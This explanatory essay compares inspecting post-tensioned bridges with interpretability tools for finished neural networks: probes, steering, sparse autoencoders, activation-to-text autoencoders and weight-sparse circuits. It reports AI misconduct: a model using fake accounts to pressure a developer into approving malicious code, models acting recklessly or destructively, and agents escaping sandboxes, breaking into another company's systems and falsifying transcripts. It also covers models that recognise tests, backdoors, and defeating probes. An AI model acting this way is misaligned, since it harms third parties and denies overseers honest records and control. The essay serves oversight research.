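In a post-tensioned concrete bridge, builders run steel cables called tendons through ducts in the concrete, pull them tight, and usually fill the ducts with grout. The tendons compress the concrete so it can span farther without cracking. The grout is meant to protect the steel from corrosion, but it also hides the steel from inspectors.

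The Ynys-y-Gwas bridge in Wales was an early example from the 1950s, with beams made of short concrete segments held together by tendons. It fell into the River Afan under its own weight in December 1985, but nobody was hurt. The Standing Committee on Structural Safety's *Seventh Report of the Committee* describes how salt, probably mostly from de-icing the road, had reached the tendons at the mortar joints between segments and corroded them. Someone had watched the bridge closely while nine 50-tonne concrete beams crossed it, and inspectors had visited every year for the previous six years without reporting any rust stains, cracks or sagging.

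In its previous report, the committee had concluded that corroding tendons would give this kind of warning and were unlikely to cause a sudden collapse. It admitted that Ynys-y-Gwas was "in complete contrast to this view", but judged the bridge exceptional and kept its general position. The British government was less confident, and on 25 September 1992 it announced that it would commission no new bridges with grouted tendons until new standards were ready, as a minister explained in Hansard (1993). Officials reviewed each bridge already in design, and those at an advanced stage went ahead, some with extra quality control.

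The government also had to find out what was inside the bridges it already owned. Hansard (1992) records a plan to carry out special inspections of about 600 post-tensioned structures on England's main roads within five years. According to Standards for Highways, these inspections found that the tendons were satisfactory in most cases, although many ducts contained voids and there was some light corrosion. Only a small number of bridges needed repairs, so the halt may look excessive in hindsight, but owners could not have identified the sound bridges by looking at them.

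The motorway bridge in Genoa that collapsed in August 2018, killing 43 people, hid its steel in a different way. According to ENR, the designer, Riccardo Morandi, hung the deck from stays, each made of around 300 steel strands encased in about a metre of concrete. Builders compressed the concrete so that it would not crack under traffic, which should have protected the strands, but inspectors could not see them. Measuring how much the stays stretched might not have revealed the damage either. *Very High Cycle Corrosion Fatigue Study of the Collapsed Polcevera Bridge, Italy* calculates that a stay could have kept almost its initial stiffness until it failed.

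However, people had some warning at Genoa. Morandi wrote in 1979 that the bridge would need constant work to remove rust, according to Jersey Evening Post's *Italy bridge designer warned in 1979 of corrosion risk* (2018). In the 1990s engineers added external steel plates along the full length of the stays at one tower, but apparently did nothing to the stays at the tower that later fell. Barry and Rosa (2018), in *Experts knew Genoa bridge had weakened 20 percent*, relay Italian reports that six months before the collapse engineers had estimated a 20% loss of strength, and that neither the ministry nor the operator restricted traffic. Easier access would have given engineers a better estimate, but the owner would still have had to act on it.

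The Carola Bridge in Dresden is a more troubling case because its owner followed the rules. At about 3 a.m. on 11 September 2024, 100 metres of its tram deck, one of three parallel concrete decks, fell into the Elbe. The last tram had crossed twenty minutes earlier, and nobody was hurt. Bridgeweb (2024) reports that more than 68% of the tendons in that deck were severely damaged. The steel had started to crack during construction, probably when moisture condensed inside ducts that builders had not yet grouted, and decades of traffic had made the cracks grow.

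German engineers had known since the 1990s that this type of steel was vulnerable. Owners following federal guidance calculated whether such a bridge would crack visibly before it lost too many tendons, and the Carola Bridge passed this check in 1996. Galvanotechnik's *Corrosion of the Carola Bridge* explains why the prediction failed. The deck contained so much steel that each broken wire caused hardly any extra stretching, so any cracks stayed very narrow. A connection to the neighbouring deck also held up the damaged one as it weakened. The City of Dresden (2025), summarising the final expert report, names both the heavily loaded cross-section and this connection as reasons for the lack of visible warning cracks. The connection probably delayed the collapse for a long time, but it also hid the damage, so a spare load path is safer when someone can tell that the bridge has started to rely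 on it.

The deck did show some signs of trouble. It had sagged by about 200 mm by 1983 and nearly 300 mm by 1992, and inspectors recorded fine cracks across it in 2000. Engineers plausibly attributed both to creep, the slow deformation of concrete under constant load. The most informative cracks would have been on top of the deck above the piers, but the road surface and tram tracks covered that area, according to Bridgeweb.

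So far, Germany has mostly responded by adding monitoring. TU Dresden's *Expert report on the collapse of the Carola Bridge* (2024) concludes that only acoustic sensors, which pick up the sound of snapping wires, could have detected this damage. The city planned to install them on the two remaining decks before demolishing those as well, and the German society for non-destructive testing has issued a guideline on the method, according to Beton- und Stahlbetonbau's *Titelbild* (2025). Such sensors can allow an existing bridge to stay in use, but they record only the wires that break after installation, so engineers still have to estimate how many had already broken.

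### Building in access

Much of the practical advice on access is simple. Laning, in *Inspectability Design*, an article by a specialist in bridge inspection, recommends that designers consider measures such as these:

- Walkways, or rails for a moving platform, where the largest inspection vehicles cannot reach. Their arms extend about 75 feet.
- Anchor points for ropes on towers and deep girders.
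- Hatches in the bottom of hollow steel girders, large enough for an extension ladder.
- Joints between lengths of girder placed over the outer lanes, so that inspectors are less likely to have to close two lanes.
- Flat ground beside the abutments (the supports at each end), and enough height under the girder ends for a person to look in.
- Space to park equipment, and fences and lamp posts that don't obstruct inspection vehicles.

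Laning also suggests avoiding some designs, such as concrete box beams placed side by side, whose inner walls nobody can see, and end walls that conceal the ends of the beams. An inspector who reviews the drawings can catch many of these problems while they are still cheap to fix. As an example of a missed opportunity, Laning cites a cable-stayed bridge that cost more than $100 million in the 1990s and had no rope anchors at the top of its towers.

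Laning argues that savings over a bridge's life can outweigh the extra cost of design and construction, but gives no totals. The Texas average of $35,000 per inspection allows a rough estimate. If a walkway cut that cost by a fifth, it would save about $260,000 over 75 years of inspections every two years. At a 3% discount rate, those savings are worth roughly $100,000 when the bridge opens. That would pay for anchor points and larger hatches, but perhaps not for a long walkway, unless the owner also counts the delays that drivers avoid.

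Providing access can also cause damage. If the seal on a girder's hatch leaks, water can collect inside and corrode the steel. Putting the hatch in the bottom keeps out most of the rain, but inspectors may then have to work above traffic. Welding a walkway bracket to a girder adds another place for a fatigue crack to start, so designers need to choose the location carefully or use bolts. The most direct way to inspect grouted tendons is to drill into the duct and look inside with an endoscope. The Standing Committee on Structural Safety warned that this could do harm, and a badly sealed hole would let in the water and salt the grout is meant to keep out.

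## How inspecting a finished neural network differs from inspecting a bridge

The inspectors in the Purdue trial missed about a third of the cracks, but they all knew what a crack was and which parts of the bridge carried the load. Bridge drawings name each part, and engineers can use stress theory to predict how much load it should carry. A finished neural network has a complete and exact file of its weights, but nobody can look up what a particular weight is for, because training, rather than a designer, set its value.

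In some respects a network is easier to inspect than a bridge. Researchers who have the weights can record every activation, repeat the same input as often as they like, and switch a component off and then restore it. The engineers who cut through a girder in Albuquerque could do so only because the bridge was due for demolition. The main difficulty with networks is working out what the measurements mean.

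### Members and load paths

A bridge member is a separate piece with a known function. The closest equivalent in a neural network is a neuron, one of the simple units in an MLP block. But the comparison fails if superposition is widespread, because many neurons would then have several unrelated functions.

Cammarata recently disputed that view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, arguing that researchers misread the main evidence for superposition. Some of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image model with almost no readable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture, made worse by weak tools. With ordinary architectural improvements and the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Engineers had made those improvements to help deep layers learn,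 so the readability was unintended.

For language models, the evidence is only weeks old. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), also from Goodfire, finds that neurons are sparse, easy to describe briefly, and predictable. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what each neuron adds to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in an open Llama model fires for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its inputs suggest two unrelated functions, but in both cases it adds the token "John". In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

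Networks may therefore have something like a bridge's members, but a large network has a great many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured what share of their neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons rose about twentyfold, so an auditor of the largest model has far more to read for every token, even if each neuron is easy to interpret.

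In a neural network, the counterpart of a bridge's load path is a circuit. Researchers can see what each component adds to the residual stream, but a component also changes what later components do, and those indirect effects don't simply add up. The forces at every joint of a bridge must balance, so an engineer can check that the whole weight has reached the ground. Researchers have no equivalent way to check that a circuit is complete, which is partly why published circuits tend to leave 20–40% of the variation in a behaviour unexplained. The path through a network also changes with the input. A question about tax and a request for a poem may use quite different neurons, whereas two trucks of the same weight in the same lane load the same members of a bridge.

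### Critical parts and self-repair

Engineers test whether a bridge member is critical by removing it, usually in a computer model, and checking whether the bridge still stands. Researchers test a network component in a similar way, by switching it off and measuring how much the output changes. But other components often make up for the loss, an effect known as self-repair.

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues switched off one attention layer of a language model at a time while it recalled facts, and found that another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that encourages backups by switching off random units during training. Rushing and Nanda, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), then removed single attention heads from models of several families and sizes and tested them on ordinary text. The repair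 was usually partial and varied a lot from one prompt to the next. Sometimes the rest of the model added back more than the head had originally contributed.

Part of the cause is that a model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before producing its output. Removing a head can shrink the stream, and the rescaling then enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda found that this alone could restore up to 30% of the head's direct effect.

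If an attention head adds 3 points to the score of the correct token, and later components add 2 points more than usual when the head is removed, then removing it lowers the score by only 1 point. A researcher who looks only at that drop will conclude that the head contributes a third of what it does. If the later components compensated fully, the researcher would conclude that the head does nothing.

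Removing components in groups can expose the backups, if the researcher knows which groups to try. OpenAI's larger open model has 36 layers of 64 attention heads, or 2,304 in total. That gives about 2.7 million pairs and 2 billion sets of three, before counting neurons.

Spare capacity in a bridge delays collapse. When one of five girders breaks, the other four carry extra load, which engineers can estimate, and the deck may sag enough for someone to notice. Spare capacity can also hide damage, as the neighbouring deck did at the Carola Bridge. Self-repair in a neural network similarly conceals from an inspector what the parts do, but it gives users little comparable protection because attention heads don't crack in service.

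Later work is more encouraging. Shone and Dunlap confirm that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong, but the neurons involved generally represent concepts related to the fact. An inspector who examines what neurons contribute, rather than only removing them, may be able to follow a fact through several paths at once.

### Damage and inspection intervals

A crack in a bridge is clearly a defect because it departs from the drawings, but a neural network has no intended state to compare it with. If a network behaves badly, it has usually learned to do so, and its weights are exactly as training left them. The fault is more like the badly designed gusset plates on the Interstate 35W bridge than like a crack.

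The best substitute for drawings is an earlier version of the same model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a model that had received extra training with the same neuron in the original. In models with deliberately planted problems, including backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, the comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. They also examined models trained to forget hazardous knowledge about hacking, and found that most of the methods seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. This approach can only reveal what the extra training changed, so a flaw already in the original model would not stand out.

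The 24-month interval for inspecting bridges has no real counterpart for neural networks, because a model's weights don't deteriorate with age and stay the same unless its developer retrains it. The inputs do change, as users find new things to ask and developers connect the model to new tools. It therefore makes more sense to inspect each new version before release and monitor it continuously in use.

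Training is the stage when something like crack growth can happen in a neural network, and developers can inspect the versions they save along the way. But nobody can calculate how fast a bad tendency in a model will grow, the way engineers use Paris' law to estimate how fast a crack will grow. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its safety argument that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

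### Probes

The simplest tool for reading a finished model is a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as its input. To build one for fraud, say, a researcher collects texts that involve fraud and texts that don't, runs them through the model and records the activation vector h at a chosen layer. The researcher then fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

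is close to 1 for the first group and close to 0 for the second. If the probe also works on new texts, the layer contains information about fraud that a weighted sum can extract. A cruder method skips the fitting and takes w to be the average activation for one group minus the average for the other.

A probe can show that information is decodable from a model, but not that the model uses it, which is the main limit that Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. For example, a model that assesses loan applications might represent the applicant's sex because the text includes a first name. A probe could read this perfectly even if changing it would make no difference to the decision. Madsen and colleagues work for Guide Labs, which builds models meant to be interpretable from the start, but this particular criticism is hard to dispute.

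Researchers can test for use by adding a multiple of w to the activations, or subtracting one, while the model runs and checking whether its behaviour changes. This is called steering. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) summarises the figures Anthropic published from steering Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without steering, the model took the misaligned action in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but it voiced suspicion of a test in more than 80% of them. The researchers found directions associated with this suspicion, some from contrasts as simple as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". When they steered the model away from those directions, it voiced less suspicion, and with some of them it misbehaved in up to 8 or 9% of cases, though most settings gave between 0 and 5%. Random directions had neither effect, so the result did not come merely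 from disturbing the model.

That is strong evidence that the directions mattered, but it is less clear what they meant. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on why an interpretability team at Google DeepMind changed course, Nanda attributes the perfect score largely to the model recognizing the test. Anthropic thinks that noticing a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and points out that even the worst steered version did no worse than the previous model, at about 11%. Both readings fit the numbers, and on either one the original score of zero was too reassuring.

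Probes have other weaknesses. Someone has to think of the concept first and find labelled examples of it. A probe that works on one kind of text may fail on another. Henry notes that researchers in 2021 found a neuron that seemed to encode one simple concept, but only until they tried a different dataset. Henry also cites a study in which Bailey and colleagues reduced a probe's recall, the share of real cases it catches, to zero. They needed access to the probe or control over training, but a developer who trained a model against its own probes could accidentally create a similar problem.

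### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a concept chosen in advance. Researchers train it on activations from a large amount of text, and it learns to turn each one into features and back again:

f = ReLU(Wh + b) , ĥ = Vf + c .

Here f holds the strengths of the features, and each column of V is one feature's direction. In the standard version, training minimises |h − ĥ|² + λΣfᵢ. The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises activity, so most features stay at zero. In the earlier example of three concepts in two numbers, a good autoencoder would turn (−0.5, 0.87) into "tax law: 1" and zeros for dogs and Portuguese. A person or another model then labels each feature after reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

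Nanda's team worked on these autoencoders for most of 2024. They spent much of that time improving reconstruction scores, and Nanda says they learned little from it. They then tried the autoencoders on practical tasks. The autoencoders did well when the researchers didn't know what was happening inside a model and wanted ideas. Simple probes and steering vectors did better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

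Korznikov and colleagues cast further doubt on the method in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). On artificial data they had built from known features, the autoencoders reproduced 71% of the variation but recovered only 9% of the features, so a good reconstruction is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. Using activations from real language models, they then compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed some of the components at random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and the gap was about as small on tests of detecting and editing concepts.

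This means that a sensible label, or a high score on those tests, is poor evidence that a feature is a real part of the model's computation. Trained features may still be meaningful, since the tests may be too easy. Nanda's finding that autoencoders help people form hypotheses still holds, as long as someone then checks those hypotheses in another way.

### Translating activations into text

The newest tools describe an activation in writing. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built one at Anthropic from two modified copies of the model under inspection (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The first copy, the verbalizer, writes a few paragraphs about an activation vector. The second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the vector from those paragraphs alone. Training rewards the verbalizer for text that leads to an accurate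 reconstruction, while teaching the reconstructor to make better use of the text.

Nothing in that objective requires the text to be true, or even readable, and training could in principle produce a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both copies on ordinary summaries of the text that had produced each activation, and then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far. They measure success as the fraction of variance explained,

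FVE = 1 − E|h − ĥ|² / E|h − h̄|² ,

where h̄ is the average activation and E means an average over many examples. Guessing the average every time scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The first stage reached 0.3–0.4 and the finished systems 0.6–0.8. The remaining 20–40% isn't necessarily unimportant, because a thought that matters a great deal to an auditor could account for very little of the variance.

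In the most convincing example, the researchers traced a fault to its source. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user's first language as "really" Russian, well before it wrote any Russian. This led the team to search the training data, where they found prompts that someone had translated into English without translating the responses, which independently confirmed what the descriptions had suggested.

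The team also tested whether the text described something the model used. When the first line of a couplet ends in "grab it", Opus 4.6 normally rhymes it with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the outputs. The steering worked about half the time, and the couplet then usually ended in "mouse" or "house".

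The tool's main fault is confabulation. Its description of a passage about a royal dynasty may name a king whom the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such claims usually get the theme right even when the details are wrong, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens. An auditor can check a claim about the input by reading the input. But auditors most need the tool for claims about what the model represents internally but does not output, which are much harder to check.

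### Systems that recognise a test

A bridge bends by the same amount under a truck whether or not an inspector is standing on it, but a language model can behave differently when its input looks like a test, and models increasingly notice when it does. In one set of tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, privately considered the possibility in about 29% of transcripts. The tests differed, so the two figures don't measure a trend. However, the technical report behind AISI's post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*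 (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

Tests can misrepresent a model's behaviour if it suspects it is being tested more often in tests than in real use. If it were equally suspicious in both, its behaviour in tests would still be a fair sample, even if it were suspicious often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found such a difference in Opus 4.6. Their descriptions mentioned evaluation more often for test transcripts than for real traffic, and less often after the researchers had made the tests more realistic. Some of this suspicion never appeared in anything the model wrote.

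Good results are also hard to interpret when a model can recognise that it is being tested. During an AISI evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to approve malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested and that newer models behaved better. They disagree about whether the newer models improved because of better training or because they were aware of the evaluation. This is hard to settle from behaviour alone, because a well-trained model and one that has recognised the test may act identically.

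Reading activations helps here because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. But an inspector can only read the activations that the test produces, and if a model behaves well because it has detected the test, the computation behind its bad behaviour may not run.

### The case for inspecting finished models

Tools for inspecting finished models have the very large advantage of working on the strongest models available. Researchers have used them on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos 5 without first making the models less capable. In its assessment of Mythos 5, for example, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and that its interpretability analyses indicate the model was aware that it was transgressing. Reading the model's outputs would have revealed the actions but might not have shown whether they were mistakes.

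Retrofitting also lets researchers apply a tool invented this year to a model trained last year. A new probe misses nothing by being applied late, because the model's weights are all still there, whereas acoustic sensors added to an old bridge deck miss any sounds it made before they were installed.

A natural language autoencoder requires training two large models in addition to the one being inspected. If each description is 200 tokens long, describing every token of a transcript means generating 200 times as many tokens as the transcript contains. A probe needs only one weighted sum per token, so a developer might run probes on everything and generate descriptions only for cases that look suspicious.

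Developers are increasingly choosing tools for their immediate usefulness. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team once aimed mainly for a full account of a network's mechanisms, which has proved difficult, and now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team changed its priorities partly because models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and partly because people investigating misconduct often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Tools that translate activations into text work well enough that Anthropic bases production monitors on them, though Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The shift supports retrofitting as a practical method, but one of the field's leading teams is also in effect admitting that a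 complete inspection of a finished model isn't close.

Based on interviews with 25 experts, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* similarly concludes that existing techniques largely work on today's systems but depend on properties, including readable internal representations, that developers may not preserve.

Even when tools for inspecting a neural network exist, investigators may not use them. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, another research group, spent six days on site investigating. Henry notes that they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts, and that the agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of those METR evaluated. The investigators could not query the main model,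 and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. As far as the published reports show, nobody examined the model's activations.

METR's review of Anthropic shows roughly how much assurance a developer can currently offer. Anthropic had argued that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and examples withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they could not test the tools themselves, and they describe their review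 as relatively lightweight. Their agreement rested mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training, so it will apply poorly to more capable models.

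## Networks with few connections

An auditor would struggle to trace a behaviour through an ordinary network even if every neuron had one clear meaning, because each neuron connects to thousands of others. Researchers at OpenAI have tried to address this by forcing nearly all the connection weights to zero during training. Some of the circuits in the resulting models are small enough to draw on a whiteboard, but the models are tiny and need a lot of computation for what they can do.

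"Sparse" can mean several things here. *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a short post by Leo Gao, who led the OpenAI work, defines activation sparsity as each feature being active only occasionally, and circuit sparsity as most features having no connection to most others. Weight sparsity means that most weights are zero, which guarantees circuit sparsity if one treats the network's own neurons and channels as its features.

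Anthropic's softmax linear units (2022) were an early attempt to build in activation sparsity, but they only discouraged small activations. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) point out in *Sparse Transformer* that such soft pressure does not guarantee that a neuron has a single meaning. A weight of exactly zero is a firmer constraint, because nothing can pass through that connection.

### Training with almost every weight at zero

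In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code, using an architecture much like that of OpenAI's GPT-2. After each training update, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring sign, and set the rest to zero. For example, if the limit were two, a matrix with the weights 0.9, −0.7, 0.1 and 0.05 would become 0.9, −0.7, 0 and 0. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later update makes it one of the largest.

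The limit started loose and tightened steadily, usually over the first half of training. By the end, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. The team also kept at least four nonzero weights for each neuron, so that fewer neurons would stop working, and zeroed all but the largest quarter of the activations in most parts of the network. They left one component dense, a table that adjusts the scores for the next token using only the current token. The table is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs of tokens.

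These limits should discourage superposition. A neuron that can read only a few channels (the individual numbers in the residual stream) can't make much use of a concept spread across hundreds of them, so training should push the network to store each concept in one or a few places.

### Finding the circuit for a task

A sparse model still contains many thousands of connections, so the team needed a way to find the ones that produce a particular behaviour. They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways to continue some Python code. In one task, the model must choose between `.add` and `+=` after a variable, depending on whether an earlier line defined it as a set or a string.

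For each task they pruned the model, deleting as much of it as they could while it still performed well. The pieces they could delete, called nodes, are very fine-grained: a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a single read from or write to a residual channel. An edge is one nonzero weight connecting two nodes. The pruning algorithm gives each node i an adjustable number τᵢ and keeps the node only if τᵢ is positive. It then searches for the values that minimise

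task loss + λ × (number of nodes kept) ,

where λ sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. Deleted nodes stay frozen at their average activation over the training data. The team usually looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token.

### How a sparse model closes a quotation

Python programmers can open a string with a single or a double quotation mark, but must close it with the same kind. In this task the opening mark follows a parenthesis, so the model sees either `("` or `('` as one token. The circuit that chooses the closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

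1. The starting vectors of the two tokens write to different residual channels, one for each kind of mark.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP read those channels. One is positive for either mark, so it detects that a quotation has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
3. An attention head in a later layer uses the detector to decide where to look and the type neuron to decide what to copy. The last token therefore attends to the opening mark, however many tokens ago it appeared, and receives its type.
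4. A positive result raises the probability of a double closing mark, and a negative result raises the probability of a single one.

In the third step, the attention head gives each token a score s and a share of attention proportional to eˢ. If the opening mark scored 8 and 20 other tokens scored 0, the mark would receive e⁸/(e⁸ + 20), or 99.3% of the attention. If the type neuron's value were +1 at a double mark and 0 elsewhere, the head would copy +0.993 to the last position.

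This circuit does the task almost perfectly when everything else is frozen, and removing it from the full model badly damages performance. The team also examined one of the circuit's nodes across all the training data and found that it was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. They admit they picked a particularly clean example. The two neurons and the attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network. The circuit uses only nine of these, but someone could plausibly check all 41 by hand.

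### An error the circuit predicted

The second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested inside another. Each opening bracket activates a detector. An attention head then attends evenly to all previous tokens, averages the detector's activation over them, and writes the result to a single channel. The model uses this channel as its measure of nesting depth. A later head produces a double bracket only if the average exceeds a threshold.

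An average is a poor way to count, because two opening brackets among 20 tokens give the same value, 0.1, as one among 10. If this is how the model works, it should treat a long nested list as flat. The OpenAI team tested this on the full, unpruned model, and it did wrongly close long nested lists with a single bracket. The errors tracked the strength of the depth channel, as they should if the explanation is right. The team could also make the model close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. Dense models of similar ability also made the long-list mistake.

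This result is better evidence of faithfulness than the circuit's size or its score on the task, because the researchers used the explanation to predict how the whole model would behave on inputs they had not used to find the explanation. An auditor would want a description of a mechanism that, like this one, reveals an unknown failure.

The bracket circuit, however, is less tidy than the quotation circuit. Its main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and some minor components that the team left out of the description have another 1,217. The team doubts that anyone could have traced the circuit without already having the task in mind. They explained a third circuit, which tracks a variable's type, only in outline. Each of the three circuits took a researcher about a day, and the team had chosen them because they looked simple.

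### Smaller circuits and larger models

Averaged over the 20 tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same training loss. At a fixed model size, removing more weights made the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Increasing the total size while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made the circuits smaller and the model more capable. A larger model has more possible positions for the same number of connections, so training can produce a better arrangement, and each neuron has fewer connections on average.

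This suggests that developers might get both capability and readability by building bigger sparse models, but progress has stalled so far. The OpenAI team had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, tens of thousands of times as many. Barez and colleagues still listed this scaling problem as open in November 2026. Longer training doesn't seem to solve the problem, because in OpenAI's experiments it lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

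Even in the sparse models, some concepts in the more complex tasks were spread across several nodes that also had other functions. Some nodes, such as the depth channel, also carry information in how strongly they activate, so a label like "inside a nested list" would be incomplete.

### Why scattered zeros are slow

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. The chips that run AI models are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers, so they are inefficient at skipping a sparse model's multiplications by zero.

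On Nvidia's H100 chip, the specialised units for matrix multiplication can perform about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip can perform about 60 trillion. The specialised units work on blocks of up to 128 by 256 numbers. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a full block contains about 33 nonzero weights, but the chip still has to move and multiply all 32,768. The slower, general-purpose units can skip zeros, but the OpenAI team found them faster only when fewer than about 1% of the weights were nonzero. Chips can also exploit a regular pattern in which at least two of every four weights are zero, but this at most doubles the speed.

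Training requires further computation and memory. A weight that is now zero might be worth restoring, so the algorithm has to compute an update for every weight, which means multiplying two dense matrices. It also stores running averages for every weight, and the model is still fairly dense early in training.

Better software could remove some of this penalty. The team put off much of the optimisation work to run experiments quickly, and they think the remaining training problems are solvable. But they expect a gap to remain even on custom hardware, because a chip that can send any weight to any arithmetic unit needs space for the wiring. They conclude that training frontier models this way will be infeasible.

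Posting on the AI Alignment Forum as leogao (2025), Gao gives the main goal as a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, which could help researchers develop a theory of how such systems think. He has never presented the method as a way to build commercial models, and in the post on types of sparsity he calls the need for special pretraining "a downside of our approach". For now, then, weight sparsity is a way to study networks under favourable conditions.

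### Whether the circuits match the model

The 16-fold result is valid only if pruning finds circuits that really exist in the model. Drori tested this in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), a replication with two-layer models trained on simple children's stories. The main finding mostly held up. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three language tasks. On the third, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable, but Drori found four reasons to distrust them.

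The first was a nonsense task. In the ordinary task, the model read a phrase such as "when rita went to the woods," and continued with "she". In the altered one, the correct continuation was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one, which no model would have learned from the stories. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The ordinary task needed about 10 nodes, so the method does distinguish the two, but there should be no circuit for a behaviour the model doesn't have.

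Pruning can also remove an important part of the computation. In the original model, one attention head attended strongly back to the name. In the pruned circuit, it attended equally to every token, and the circuit worked only because the remaining nodes responded to names and almost nothing else.

Pruning also changed the meaning of some nodes. One was positive for male names in the full model but negative for female names in the pruned one. Another separated questions from statements only after pruning. Labels for these nodes based on the pruned circuit would have been wrong for the full model.

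The last test is the most worrying for an auditor because it shows that pruning can find a circuit that uses a different rule from the full model. Drori gave a model sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", which should continue with "him". The two people always had opposite genders during pruning, so a circuit could choose the right pronoun either by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second person's. These rules disagree when both people have the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of same-gender sentences, so it must mostly have used the first rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times and kept the 77 runs that performed well on the original sentences. Many of the resulting circuits used the second rule and were wrong on almost every same-gender sentence.

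Part of the problem comes from the rescaling step, which also contributes to self-repair. Rescaling can make a few nodes with a weak effect look sufficient. When Drori fixed the rescaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger. Fixing it made them generalise better in one model but worse in another, so it isn't a complete solution.

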